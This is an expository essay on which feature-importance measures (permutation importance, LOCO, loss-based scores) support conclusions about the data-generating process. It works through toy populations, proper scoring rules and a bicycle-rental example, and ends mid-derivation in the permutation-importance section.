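# Which feature-importance measures describe the data-generating process

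## What an importance score can be a statement about

Feature-importance methods give each input of a predictive model a number, which is larger the more the predictions gain from that input. Statisticians call the inputs features and the quantity to be predicted the target. The methods became popular because many modern models, such as random forests (averages over many decision trees) and neural networks, predict well but have no short list of coefficients to read. An engineer may only want to check what a model uses, but scientists often train a model on records of patients, genes or weather and then read its importance scores as findings about the patients, genes or weather themselves. Only some scores support this reading, and they do so under conditions that one can state exactly.

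*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) shows the difficulty on a well-known dataset of bicycle rentals. The records come from Capital Bikeshare, the rental system of Washington, D.C., and cover 2011 and 2012, according to *Bike-Sharing Dataset*, a documentation page for the Python package Effector. The daily version has 731 rows, one per day, and 12 features, including temperature, humidity, wind speed, season, day of the week and the number of days since the start of 2011. The target is the number of bicycles rented that day. An imaginary data scientist wants to predict rentals and to learn which features are associated with them. She trains a random forest with default settings. On days held out from training, its root-mean-square error is 623 rentals and its R-squared is 0.90, so its predictions account for 90% of the day-to-day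 variance.

She then computes two importance scores for every feature. For permutation importance, she shuffles the feature's values among the test days and records how much the forest's squared error grows. For leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) importance, she trains a new forest without the feature and records how much worse it predicts. Ewald and colleagues report different rankings for the two scores. Under permutation importance, the number of days since the start of 2011 comes first, followed by temperature, year, humidity, season and month. Under LOCO, temperature comes first, followed by humidity, the general weather situation, season, wind speed and the number of days.

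Both lists are calculated correctly, but the data scientist still cannot tell which feature matters most for bicycle rentals, or what, if anything, she may conclude about rentals. People in her position seldom have a principled way to resolve this. Ewald and colleagues cite a study in which Krishna and colleagues asked practitioners from industry and science to choose between explanation methods and give their reasons. Most used superficial criteria, such as a method's year of publication or whether its output matched what they already believed.

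### The model, the population and the causes

"Temperature is important" can be a claim about the random forest, the pattern of bicycle rentals in the city, or the reasons people rent bicycles.

Once training ends, the forest is a fixed function that takes 12 numbers and returns a prediction. We can study how that function behaves regardless of whether it is right about bicycles, and sometimes that is the proper thing to study. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, describe a bank that uses a model to decide on loans, and a rejected applicant who wants to know what to change. The bank's model made the decision, so the applicant needs an explanation of that model, including its errors. Changing a feature the model doesn't use cannot help, even if that feature really is associated with default. Chen and colleagues call this kind of explanation "true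 to the model".

Their contrasting case comes from cancer research. Biologists measure the activity of genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia and look for the genes that determine how the cancer responds to a drug. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a drug response from 40 of them plus noise, so that they knew which genes mattered. They then fitted a lasso, a regression method that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. A lasso tends to keep a few genes from a correlated group and drop the rest, and another equally accurate model might keep different ones. A gene with a coefficient of zero can therefore still carry information about the response. Biologists want to find those genes whichever regression was fitted, so an explanation here should be "true to the data".

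Models that predict equally well can still differ considerably in the importance they assign to features. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares trees, linear models and neural networks that make equivalent predictions. When all models were trained on the same split of the data, those within one class agreed perfectly in their attributions (each feature's share in a prediction), with a correlation of 1.000. Models from different classes often disagreed. Over 93,510 comparisons, the standardised difference between classes was 0.92, above the 0.8 conventionally considered large. A feature ranking from a random forest may therefore depend partly on the choice of model class.

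The population is the joint distribution of features and target that a researcher would see with unlimited data, meaning how often each combination of values occurs. The data-generating process is the real mechanism that produced the records, which in this case includes the weather, the calendar and the riders' habits. A researcher can learn about that mechanism from observation only through the joint distribution.

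Importance scores are computed from a model, so a claim about the population needs an argument that connects the two. Ewald and colleagues treat the model as a surrogate for the process, as do Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*. The reasoning is that a model that predicts about as well as possible must use nearly all the information that helps prediction, so what it gains from a feature should be close to what there is to gain. This argument can fail when the model is poor, and it can fail even when the model is perfect, because the data may not determine how a perfect model uses its features. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) gives a small example. Let $X_2$ be an exact copy of $X_1$, and let the target equal both. The rules "predict $x_2$" and "predict the average of $x_1$ and $x_2$"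 are both right in every case that can occur. They differ only at combinations such as $x_1 = 2$, $x_2 = 0$, which the population never produces. A measure that evaluates the model at such combinations will score $X_1$ differently under the two rules, even though the population is the same.

Importance scores describe prediction when no one intervenes, so they don't establish causes. König (2023), in *If Interpretability Is the Answer, What Is the Question?*, uses the example of mosquitoes in Sweden. Mosquitoes and tourists both prefer the summer, so mosquito numbers and tourism income rise and fall together, and a model could well use one to predict the other. But breeding mosquitoes would not attract tourists. Similarly, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the results of methods that explain single predictions become causal only under assumptions that people rarely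 state and that hold even more rarely.

### Loss, and the best possible prediction

To measure what a model gains from a feature, one first needs a measure of how wrong a prediction is. A loss function $L(y, f(x))$ supplies it: it takes the true value $y$ and the model's prediction $f(x)$ and returns a penalty. Squared loss is $(y - f(x))^2$. Cross-entropy loss applies to models that output probabilities, and equals minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. Averaging over the whole population gives the expected loss, also called risk:

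$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[L(Y, f(X))\right].$$

Here $X = (X_1, \dots, X_p)$ is the vector of features and $Y$ is the target. The forest's expected squared loss is estimated at about 388,000 squared rentals, and its error of 623 rentals is the square root of that estimate.

An optimal predictor is a function of the features with the lowest possible expected loss. Under squared loss, as König sets out, it is the conditional expectation $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$, the average of the target among all cases with the same feature values. Under cross-entropy loss, it is the full set of conditional probabilities $P(Y \mid X)$. Nobody knows the optimal predictor for bicycle rentals. An R-squared of 0.90 leaves a tenth of the variance unexplained, but that figure alone doesn't show how much of the remainder is unavoidable randomness and how much is due to patterns the forest missed.

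Statisticians also distinguish the estimand, the population quantity that a measure would return with unlimited data, from the estimate, which a researcher computes from a sample. Reyero Lobo and colleagues want researchers to write down the estimand before they choose an algorithm. Uncertainty about the model then affects the estimation and the statistical guarantees, but not the definition of importance.

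That is good advice, but a measure that takes a trained model as given may not describe the data-generating process, even when there is no estimation error. With unlimited test days, the data scientist would learn exactly how much accuracy her forest loses when she shuffles temperature. But the forest would be no closer to the optimal predictor, so its score could still mislead her about rentals. If the optimal predictor replaces the forest, the estimand depends only on the population, provided the measure uses only combinations of feature values that occur in it. Most theorems that link importance to the data-generating process make this substitution, so applying them to a forest with default settings requires the strong assumption that the forest predicts optimally.

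### Association alone, and association given the rest

Even when a model predicts well and the interest is in the population, "important" is ambiguous. Ewald and colleagues imagine a doctor with measurements of several biomarkers and a record of who has a disease. The doctor may want to know which biomarkers are associated with the disease, or whether a certain biomarker needs to be measured when the others already have been. These two questions can have different answers for the same biomarker.

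A feature $X_j$ is marginally independent of the target if knowing the feature, and nothing else, leaves the distribution of the target as it was:

$$P(Y \mid X_j) = P(Y).$$

It is conditionally independent of the target if it adds nothing once one knows all the other features, for which the usual symbol is $X_{-j}$:

$$P(Y \mid X_j, X_{-j}) = P(Y \mid X_{-j}).$$

A feature that satisfies this last equation is a null feature. Both equations concern the whole distribution of the target, its spread as well as its average. One can also take an intermediate case and condition on only a chosen subset of the features. The doctor might ask whether two particular blood values could together replace a third.

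### Reading a zero and reading a non-zero score

A measure is sound for one of these relations if a non-zero score always implies that kind of dependence, and complete if a score of zero always implies the corresponding independence. The two inferences need separate justification. The relation must also be named, since a measure may be sound for marginal dependence but unsound for conditional dependence.

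Soundness requires every independent feature to score zero. When it fails, the researcher reports false discoveries. When completeness fails, the researcher discards features that carry information. Neither property is useful alone, because a measure that returns 0 for every feature is sound, and one that returns 1 for every feature is complete.

Much recent theory starts from what a score of zero should mean. Raskutti and colleagues borrow the logic of the null hypothesis in classical statistics and ask, for each measure, what it would mean for a feature to be irrelevant in the population. Reyero Lobo and colleagues propose a "minimal axiom" that a measure should be zero if and only if the feature is conditionally independent of the target given all the other features. This axiom requires both soundness and completeness, but it doesn't constrain the size of non-zero scores. Satisfying it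 is therefore enough to separate null features from the rest, but not to justify ranking temperature above humidity.

### Four small populations

The bicycle data are poorly suited to checking any of this because nobody knows which of the 12 features are null. Artificial populations make checking easier because their construction determines which features are null. The four populations below have two features each, and $e$ is noise with mean zero, independent of both features.

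In PROXY, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are jointly normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.6, and the target is $Y = X_1 + e$. The formula doesn't include $X_2$, but $X_2$ tends to be high when $X_1$ is high, so $X_2$ alone helps predict $Y$. $X_2$ is marginally dependent on $Y$ but conditionally independent of it given $X_1$, so it doesn't improve the prediction once $X_1$ is known. Reyero Lobo and colleagues run an experiment on a similar case with the same correlation.

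SUPPRESSOR keeps the same features and changes the target to $Y = X_1 - 0.6X_2 + e$. We can write $X_1 = 0.6X_2 + R$, where $R$ is the part of $X_1$ that $X_2$ doesn't predict. Because the features are jointly normal, $R$ is independent of $X_2$, and its variance is $1 - 0.36 = 0.64$. Substituting gives $Y = R + e$, so $X_2$ alone is useless for predicting $Y$. But it is useful alongside $X_1$, because subtracting $0.6X_2$ from $X_1$ leaves $R$. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. It is marginally independent of the target but conditionally dependent on it, the reverse of its position in PROXY.

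In INTERACTION, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent fair signs, each $+1$ or $-1$ with probability one half, and $Y = X_1X_2 + e$. Given only $X_1$, the product is still equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$, so $X_1$ alone is useless for predicting $Y$, and by symmetry so is $X_2$. Together they determine everything about $Y$ except the noise. Apart from the noise, this is the "exclusive or" of logic with different labels, which Ewald and colleagues use to show that conditional dependence does not imply marginal dependence. Raskutti and colleagues prove that if $X_j$ is independent of the other features and null, it is also marginally independent of the target. The converse fails in INTERACTION, where $X_1$ is independent of $X_2$ and marginally independent of $Y$ but is not null.

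In TWO-BLOCK, the pair $(X_1, X_2)$ is equally likely to fall in the lower block, $[0,1] \times [0,1]$, or the upper block, $[2,3] \times [2,3]$, and is uniform within each. The target is $Y = e$ in the lower block and $Y = 1 + e$ in the upper. Either feature alone reveals the block, since only the upper block has values of 2 or more, so each feature is marginally dependent on $Y$. Each is also null, because the other feature already reveals the block and the position within the block does not affect $Y$. A researcher can therefore drop either feature without losing information about $Y$, but dropping both loses all of it.

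| Population | Feature | Marginally independent of $Y$? | Conditionally independent of $Y$, given the other feature? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROXY | $X_1$ | no | no |
| PROXY | $X_2$ | no | yes |
| SUPPRESSOR | $X_1$ | no | no |
| SUPPRESSOR | $X_2$ | yes | no |
| INTERACTION | $X_1$ and $X_2$ | yes | no |
| TWO-BLOCK | $X_1$ and $X_2$ | no | yes |

The idea behind TWO-BLOCK comes from Peters (2014), *On the Intersection Property of Conditional Independence*. Under the intersection property, if the target is independent of $X_1$ given $X_2$, and independent of $X_2$ given $X_1$, then it is independent of the pair. TWO-BLOCK violates this property. The property holds whenever every combination of feature values has positive density. Peters showed that, for continuous densities, a weaker condition is enough. The region of possible combinations may consist of separate pieces, provided that the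 pieces form a chain in which each shares some value of $X_1$, or some value of $X_2$, with the next. The two squares in TWO-BLOCK have no values of either feature in common. If the upper square is moved down to $[2,3] \times [0.5,1.5]$, values of $X_2$ between 0.5 and 1 occur in both blocks and no longer identify the block. For those values $X_1$ supplies the missing information, so it is no longer null. Real data with two well-separated groups, and several features that each identify the group, can come close to the original arrangement.

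PROXY and SUPPRESSOR also show that a measure that is complete for one of the two relations cannot be sound for the other. A measure that is complete for marginal dependence must give $X_2$ a non-zero score in PROXY, where $X_2$ is null, so it is not sound for conditional dependence. A measure that is complete for conditional dependence must give $X_2$ a non-zero score in SUPPRESSOR, where $X_2$ is marginally independent, so it is not sound for marginal dependence. A measure can still be complete for both relations, and its zeros then rule out both kinds of dependence. Ewald and colleagues therefore go too far, taken literally, when they write that no score can give insight into more than one type of association at the same time. But a non-zero score from such a measure leaves open which kind is present, so whatever score she uses, the data scientist must still decide which relation between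 weather and rentals she wants to know.

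## Kinds of irrelevance and the losses that can detect them

A score of zero rules out only the effects that the loss function can detect. If the data scientist uses squared loss, temperature could score zero even if it makes daily rentals much more variable. It could also score zero when she only counts how often her model correctly predicts a busy day, even if temperature changes the chance of one. To say what each loss can establish, we need to define exactly the ways a feature can be irrelevant.

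| Kind of irrelevance | Condition |
|---|---|
| Marginal independence | $P(Y \mid X_j) = P(Y)$ |
| Conditional independence given all other features | $P(Y \mid X) = P(Y \mid X_{-j})$ |
| Conditional independence given a chosen subset $X_G$ | $P(Y \mid X_j, X_G) = P(Y \mid X_G)$ |
| Conditional mean independence | $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_{-j}]$ |
| Functional independence | $f(x) = g(x_{-j})$ for every $x$, for some function $g$ |
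| Risk irrelevance | $R^*_{-j} = R^*$ |

Functional independence is a property of a prediction function $f$ and involves no data. Raskutti and colleagues distinguish it from a zero slope at a single point. For example, $f(x) = x_1^2$ is flat at $x_1 = 0$ but depends on $x_1$. Risk irrelevance compares $R^*$, the lowest expected loss that any model in some class can reach using all the features, to $R^*_{-j}$, the lowest without $X_j$. It therefore depends on the loss and the model class as well as the population. The remaining conditions depend only on the population.

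### How the conditions are related

PROXY and SUPPRESSOR showed that marginal and conditional independence do not imply each other. Independence given one subset of features also doesn't imply independence given another, and Ewald and colleagues point out that adding an unrelated feature is enough to show this. Suppose we add a third feature $X_3$ that is independent of everything else. In INTERACTION, $X_1$ is then independent of $Y$ given $X_3$ alone, but not given $X_2$ and $X_3$. In PROXY, $X_2$ depends on $Y$ given $X_3$ alone, but not given $X_1$ and $X_3$.

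*MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) gives conditions under which independence should carry over from smaller subsets to larger ones. It uses a causal graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effect, and the conditions require that the target causes none of the features. They also require faithfulness, which means every independence in the population follows from the shape of the graph rather than from an exact cancellation. SUPPRESSOR and INTERACTION both violate faithfulness. If the coefficient of $X_2$ in SUPPRESSOR were $-0.5$ instead of $-0.6$, $X_2$ would no longer be marginally independent of $Y$. If $X_2$ in INTERACTION were $+1$ with probability 0.6, the expected target given $X_1$ would be $0.2X_1$ instead of zero.

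Zheng and Raskutti conclude that a feature independent of the target given some subset stays independent given every larger subset. This conclusion is too strong. Suppose $X_1$ and $X_3$ are independent causes of $X_2$, and $X_3$ also causes $Y$. On its own, $X_1$ is uninformative about $Y$. But if $X_2$ is high although $X_1$ is low, then $X_3$ is probably high, and so $Y$ probably is too. $X_1$ therefore becomes informative once $X_2$ is known, and stops being informative once $X_3$ is also known. The conclusion does hold when the larger subset is the full set of features, provided the graph leaves out no common causes. A feature that is not null must then have an arrow into $Y$, so by faithfulness it depends on $Y$ given any subset.

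Conditional independence implies conditional mean independence, because equal distributions have equal means. The converse also holds in the four populations, since the features only shift the target up or down and the noise has the same distribution everywhere. The converse fails when a feature changes the spread of the target but not its mean.

### When equal loss means conditional independence

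Risk irrelevance is the condition closest to what importance measures compute. It is equivalent to conditional independence if the model predicts a full distribution for the target and the loss is suitable for scoring that distribution.

A scoring rule is a loss $\ell(y, Q)$ for a forecast that is itself a probability distribution $Q$, such as "rain with probability 0.7", when the outcome turns out to be $y$. Meteorologists developed much of the theory, which Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, set out in general form. They treat scores as rewards, so the signs below are the reverse of theirs. If outcomes really follow the distribution $P$, the extra expected loss from forecasting $Q$ instead of $P$ is

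$$d(P, Q) = \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim P}\left[\ell(Y, Q)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim P}\left[\ell(Y, P)\right].$$

The scoring rule is proper if $d(P,Q)$ is never negative, which means that no forecast does better on average than the true distribution. It is strictly proper if $d(P,Q)$ is also positive whenever $Q$ differs from $P$, which means that every other forecast does worse on average.

The lemma of Raskutti and colleagues assumes that the loss is strictly proper and the expected losses are finite. It also assumes that the model class contains the true distribution of the target given all the features, $P(Y \mid X)$, and the true distribution given all but $X_j$, $P(Y \mid X_{-j})$. Under these assumptions, $R^*_{-j} = R^*$ if and only if $X_j$ is conditionally independent of $Y$ given $X_{-j}$.

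1. Take any rule that turns feature values $x$ into a forecast $q(x)$. At each $x$, its expected loss exceeds that of the true distribution $P(Y \mid X = x)$ by $d(P(Y \mid X = x), q(x))$, which is never negative. So $P(Y \mid X)$ achieves the lowest possible loss, $R^*$.
2. The same argument, applied to the features $X_{-j}$ alone, shows that $P(Y \mid X_{-j})$ achieves $R^*_{-j}$.
3. $P(Y \mid X_{-j})$ is also one of the rules that step 1 compares with $P(Y \mid X)$. Averaging over the population gives
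$$R^*_{-j} - R^* = \mathbb{E}\left[d\big(P(Y \mid X),\, P(Y \mid X_{-j})\big)\right].$$
4. If $X_j$ is null, the two distributions are equal and the difference is zero. Conversely, if the difference is zero, then a quantity that is never negative has an average of zero, so it equals zero with probability one. Because the loss is strictly proper, the two distributions must then be equal, which means that $X_j$ is null.

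For their richness condition, Raskutti and colleagues instead assume that whenever the two lowest losses are equal, some rule without $X_j$ can represent the true distribution. This nearly assumes the harder half of the result. Requiring the class to contain the two true distributions, as above, is enough.

The lemma also applies to groups of features. Zheng and Raskutti show that a subset of features predicts as well as the full set exactly when the target is independent of the remaining features given that subset. As TWO-BLOCK shows, the test for a group is separate from the tests for its members.

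Cross-entropy loss, $-\log q(y)$, is strictly proper, and under this loss $d(P,Q)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The loss difference in step 3 then becomes

$$R^*_{-j} - R^* = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(Y \mid X)}{P(Y \mid X_{-j})}\right] = I(Y; X_j \mid X_{-j}).$$

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, the average amount of information that $X_j$ adds about $Y$ once the other features are known. It is zero exactly when $X_j$ is null, and its unit is the nat if the logarithms are natural. Ewald and colleagues use the same identity, which they credit to Covert and colleagues, with an arbitrary subset $X_G$ in place of $X_{-j}$. We can therefore use a model that is optimal under cross-entropy to answer the doctor's question about replacing one biomarker with two others.

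### Squared loss and changes in spread

Most regression models return a single number, and squared loss is computed from only that prediction and the outcome. Squared loss can also score a forecast distribution by its mean. This score is proper but not strictly proper, because two different forecasts with the same mean get the same score. According to *Prediction scores*, in the documentation for the statistical software package inlabru, the typical weakness of scores that are proper but not strictly proper is that they depend only on a summary of the forecast, such as its mean or median.

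The best prediction under squared loss is the conditional mean, so removing $X_j$ raises the lowest possible loss by

$$R^*_{-j} - R^* = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_{-j}]\right)^2\right].$$

Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2025), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, write the same quantity as the average variance of $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$ given $X_{-j}$. It is zero exactly when conditional mean independence holds. A non-zero value still proves that the feature is not null, since a null feature cannot change the mean. With an optimal model, squared loss is therefore sound but not complete for detecting conditional dependence.

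Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be independent standard normal features, and let $Y$ be normal with mean $X_2$ and variance $\exp(X_1)$. Ewald and colleagues use $X_1$ itself as the variance in their version of this example, but that would make the variance negative half the time. The best prediction under squared loss is $X_2$, with an expected loss of $\sqrt{e} \approx 1.65$, whether or not $X_1$ is available. The loss difference for $X_1$ is therefore zero, even though $X_1$ strongly affects how far $Y$ tends to fall from its mean. When $X_1 = -2$, the chance that $Y$ lies more than one unit from $X_2$ is about 0.7%, and when $X_1 = 2$ it is about 71%.

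Switching to cross-entropy does not help if the model can only predict normal distributions with one common variance $\sigma^2$. The loss for such a forecast with mean $f(x)$ is

$$\frac{(y - f(x))^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2),$$

so the best $f$ is again the conditional mean, and the lowest expected loss depends on the features only through the mean squared error. That error is 1.65 with or without $X_1$, and the difference is again zero. The loss is strictly proper, but the lemma does not apply, because the model class doesn't contain the true distribution. To detect $X_1$, the model must be able to predict a different spread for different cases.

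Reyero Lobo and colleagues accept this limit. They argue that predictive models generally capture only the target's mean, and that scientific inference through such a model cannot go beyond it. This is true of a forest that averages rentals, but some models predict entire distributions. In *MMD-based Variable Importance for Distributional Random Forest*, Bénard, Näf and Josse (2023) use a forest that estimates the full conditional distribution of the target. They drop each feature, refit, and measure how far the predicted distributions move. This measure can detect a feature that changes the distribution without changing the mean. They prove that it is consistent, meaning it approaches its estimand as the data grow.

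The continuous ranked probability score is a strictly proper alternative to cross-entropy for numeric targets. It takes the forecast probability that the target is at most $z$, subtracts 1 if the actual value is at most $z$ and 0 otherwise, and integrates the squared difference over all $z$. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) lists it among the strictly proper rules, and Gneiting and Raftery suggest that it might serve as a standard score for forecasts of real-valued quantities. To find out if weather affects how predictable rentals are, a data scientist could combine this score with a distributional forest.

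### Accuracy and changes in probability

When the target is a category, researchers often report accuracy, the share of correct predictions. A feature affects accuracy only if it changes which category is most likely.

Suppose that the only feature $X$ is the result of a fair coin toss, and that $Y = 1$ has probability 0.7 after heads and 0.6 after tails. Without the coin, $Y = 1$ has probability 0.65, so the best prediction is always 1 and the accuracy is 65%. With the coin, the best prediction is still always 1, and the accuracy is still 65%. The importance of $X$ under accuracy is zero, though $X$ clearly changes the distribution of $Y$. Cross-entropy registers the change. The mutual information between $X$ and $Y$ is

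$$H(0.65) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[H(0.7) + H(0.6)\right] \approx 0.0055 \text{ nats},$$

where $H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$ is the expected cross-entropy loss of the best forecast when the probability of $Y = 1$ is $p$. If the probability after tails were 0.4 instead, the best prediction would switch to 0 after tails. Knowing the coin would then raise the accuracy from 55% to 65%.

This limitation is easy to overlook because, as *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance* (2026) notes, the optimal prediction under accuracy, cross-entropy and squared loss alike is the conditional mean or a simple function of it. For accuracy, that function records only whether the probability is above one half. A feature is strongly relevant if it is not null, and the thesis *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) warns that feature selection guided only by accuracy can discard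 even some strongly relevant features. It would discard the only feature in the coin example.

With a binary target, squared loss also avoids the problem. If $Y$ is 0 or 1, its mean is the probability of a 1, which determines the whole distribution. *cc-Shapley* (2026) shows that squared loss and cross-entropy then have the same optimal prediction, $P(Y = 1 \mid X)$. *Floodgate* (2020) uses the same fact to show that a feature leaves the conditional mean unchanged only if it is conditionally independent of the target. In the coin example, knowing $X$ lowers the best squared loss slightly, from 0.2275 to 0.225.

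The shortcut does not work for three categories coded as 0, 1 and 2. If $Y$ is always 1 after heads, and is 0 or 2 with equal probability after tails, its mean is 1 either way, so squared loss on the code gives the coin no importance. Predicting a probability for each category and adding up the three squared errors solves this, because the sum is a strictly proper score.

### Model classes that are too poor

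A restricted model class can make a null feature look important. Raskutti and colleagues give an example in which $X_1$ is uniform on $(-1, 1)$ and both $X_2$ and $Y$ equal $X_1^2$. Given $X_1$, the feature $X_2$ adds nothing, so it is null. But suppose that the researcher uses only linear models, $\beta_0 + \beta_1x_1 + \beta_2x_2$, with squared loss. With both features, the model $f(x) = x_2$ is perfect. Without $X_2$, no straight line in $x_1$ can follow the parabola. Because $X_1$ and $X_1^2$ are uncorrelated, the best line is flat at the mean, $1/3$, and its expected loss is

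$$\mathrm{Var}(X_1^2) = \mathbb{E}[X_1^4] - \left(\mathbb{E}[X_1^2]\right)^2 = \frac{1}{5} - \frac{1}{9} = \frac{4}{45} \approx 0.089.$$

The null feature $X_2$ thus gets a loss difference of $4/45$. The difference would be zero in a model class that includes $x_1^2$. The problem persists even when $X_2$ is not an exact function of $X_1$. With independent noise of variance $4/45$ added to $X_2$, the feature is still null, but the linear models give it a difference of $2/45$.

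A poor model class can also miss features that are not null. In INTERACTION, both features are uncorrelated with $Y = X_1X_2 + e$, so the best linear model is the constant zero and each feature gets a loss difference of zero. The cause is the linear class rather than squared loss, since the conditional mean, $X_1X_2$, depends on both features.

The bicycle data contain a case of the first kind. The month, season and day of the week are exact functions of another feature, the number of days since the start of 2011, so they must be null whatever the pattern of rentals. Yet Ewald and colleagues infer from non-zero LOCO scores that all three are conditionally associated with rentals. Their theorem requires optimal models, and the forest is not optimal. To recover the day of the week from a running count of days, a tree would have to split the count at hundreds of places. A separate column for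 the day of the week makes those splits unnecessary, so a forest refitted without that column predicts worse, even though no information has been lost.

### When functional independence is enough

Several importance measures only test whether a model's output changes when a feature changes. Whether we can infer anything about conditional independence from such a test depends on how noise enters the target and which combinations of feature values occur.

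Raskutti and colleagues prove that functional and conditional independence coincide when the target is an exact function of the features, under some regularity conditions, but real targets are rarely free of noise. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *Conditional Feature Importance revisited*, work instead with additive noise:

$$Y = m(X) + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \text{ independent of } X, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon] = 0.$$

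Here $m(X)$ is the conditional mean. If $m$ does not use $X_j$, then the distribution of $Y$ given $X$ is the noise distribution shifted by an amount that depends only on $X_{-j}$, so $X_j$ is null. Conversely, if $X_j$ is null, then $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_{-j}]$, so one can write $m$ without $X_j$. Only the first implication needs the noise assumption. The example with variance $\exp(X_1)$ violates that assumption because the size of the noise depends on $X_1$. For binary targets, Reyero Lobo and colleagues obtain the same equivalence by assuming that the probability of $Y = 1$ is a one-to-one function of $m(X)$.

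They call these assumptions necessary for the equivalence, but it is enough that the distribution of the target depends on the features only through its mean. Poisson counts meet this condition, even though their variance equals their mean and the noise therefore depends on the features. Daily rentals could well vary more in summer simply because there are more of them, and that alone would not break the equivalence. It would fail if, say, weekends were less predictable than weekdays with the same expected number of rentals.

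TWO-BLOCK satisfies the additive-noise condition, and neither of its features is an exact function of the other, which is the only restriction that Reyero Lobo and colleagues place on the features. The optimal prediction under squared loss is 0 in the lower block and 1 in the upper. One can compute it by checking whether $x_1$ is at least 2, checking whether $x_2$ is at least 2, or averaging the two results. All three rules are optimal, but the averaging rule depends on both features even though both are null. As with an exact copy of a feature, the rules disagree only at combinations that never occur, such as $x_1 = 0.5$, $x_2 = 2.5$. The equivalence therefore holds only in the weaker sense that some optimal rule does not use the null feature, though others may.

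TWO-BLOCK also undermines a common way of reading a list of null features. Reyero Lobo and colleagues describe the features that are not null as the smallest set that makes the target independent of all the others. In TWO-BLOCK every feature is null, so that set is empty, yet the two features together determine the mean of $Y$. *On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence* (2025) describes the general pattern. If a quantity can be computed from either of two variables alone, as the block can, it is conditionally independent of each given the other. Peters proves that the intersection property can fail only in this way for continuous densities. Once one knows which group of connected pieces a case belongs to, two features that are each null given the other carry no further information about the target, even jointly.

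For features with finitely many values, *Generating Graphoids from Generalised Conditional Probability* (2013) gives a condition under which the intersection property holds. Each square of a chessboard represents a combination of values of two features, and the combinations that occur are marked. The property holds if, for every possible setting of the remaining features, a rook can travel between any two marked squares by stopping only on marked squares. In a chessboard version of TWO-BLOCK, the rook cannot leave the block in which it starts, so the condition fails.

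A connected region is enough to make a list of null features safe to combine, but not to make every optimal model functionally independent of them. Suppose that $X_2$ always lies within 0.1 of $X_1$, that the pairs fill this band, and that $Y = X_1 + e$. The band is connected and $X_2$ is null. The rule $f(x) = x_1$ is optimal, but so is

$$f(x) = x_1 + \max\left(0,\; |x_1 - x_2| - 0.1\right),$$

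because the added term is zero throughout the band. Outside the band, this second rule depends on $x_2$. If every combination of feature values has positive density, there is no outside, and no continuous optimal predictor under squared loss can depend on a null feature.

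## Permutation importance

Permutation feature importance (PFI) is the rise in a trained model's loss when random values replace the real values of one feature. Leo Breiman proposed it in 2001, in the article that introduced random forests. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, say it is popular because it takes little computation, works with any model, has no settings to tune and is easy to explain.

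For a model $f$ and a feature $X_j$,

$$\mathrm{PFI}_j = \mathbb{E}\left[L(Y, f(X'))\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[L(Y, f(X))\right].$$

Here $X'$ is the feature vector $X$ with $X_j$ replaced by a new value $\tilde X_j$, which has the same distribution as $X_j$ but is independent of the target and all the features. A researcher estimates the score from test data in four steps.

1. Compute the model's average loss on the test data.
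2. Shuffle the values of $X_j$ among the rows, and leave the other features and the target in place.
3. Compute the average loss of the same model on the shuffled data.
4. Subtract the original loss from the new one, then repeat with fresh shuffles and average the differences.

Breiman's version does not need separate test data. Each tree in a random forest trains on a random sample of the rows and is tested on the remaining rows, called out-of-bag rows.

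In the bicycle data, shuffling temperature can give a January day a July temperature. The forest must then predict rentals for a kind of day absent from its training data, and much of the argument about PFI concerns such predictions.

### Scores for an arbitrary model

With an arbitrary model, a feature can score highly even if it is independent of the target. Ewald and colleagues give an example in which $X_2$ is an exact copy of $X_1$, $Y$ is independent of both, and all three variables are standard normal. The model $f(x) = x_1 - x_2$ always predicts 0 because the two features are equal, so its expected squared loss is $\mathbb{E}[Y^2] = 1$. Replacing $X_1$ with an independent copy $\tilde X_1$ raises the loss to $\mathrm{Var}(Y - \tilde X_1 + X_2) = 3$, so the PFI of $X_1$ is 2.

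The model $x_1 - x_2$ is an optimal predictor, because the mean of $Y$ is 0 whatever the feature values are, and the model predicts 0 in every case that can occur. Its predictions are wrong only at combinations of feature values that the shuffling creates.

König, Molnar and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Feature Importance*, prove that a non-zero score, even when nothing is known about the model, implies that $X_j$ depends either on the target or on the other features given the target. If $X_j$ were independent of everything else, replacing it with an independent draw from its own distribution would change neither the joint distribution nor the expected loss, so the score would be zero. In the example, the whole score comes from the dependence between the two copies.

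This result also means that a column of random numbers, independent of everything else, has an expected score of zero on test data, even if an overfitted model uses it. That isn't guaranteed on training data, where the model has already adapted to chance patterns. Ewald and colleagues therefore advise researchers to compute importance only on data the model has not seen.

Zero and negative scores are also hard to interpret. A relevant feature scores zero if the model doesn't use it. If $Y = X_1 + e$ and the model predicts $-x_1$, then $X_1$ scores $-2$, because permuting its values reduces the prediction error.

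### Scores for the optimal predictor

Now let the model be $m(X) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$, the optimal predictor under squared loss. Its error after the replacement is

$$Y - m(X') = \left[Y - m(X)\right] + \left[m(X) - m(X')\right].$$

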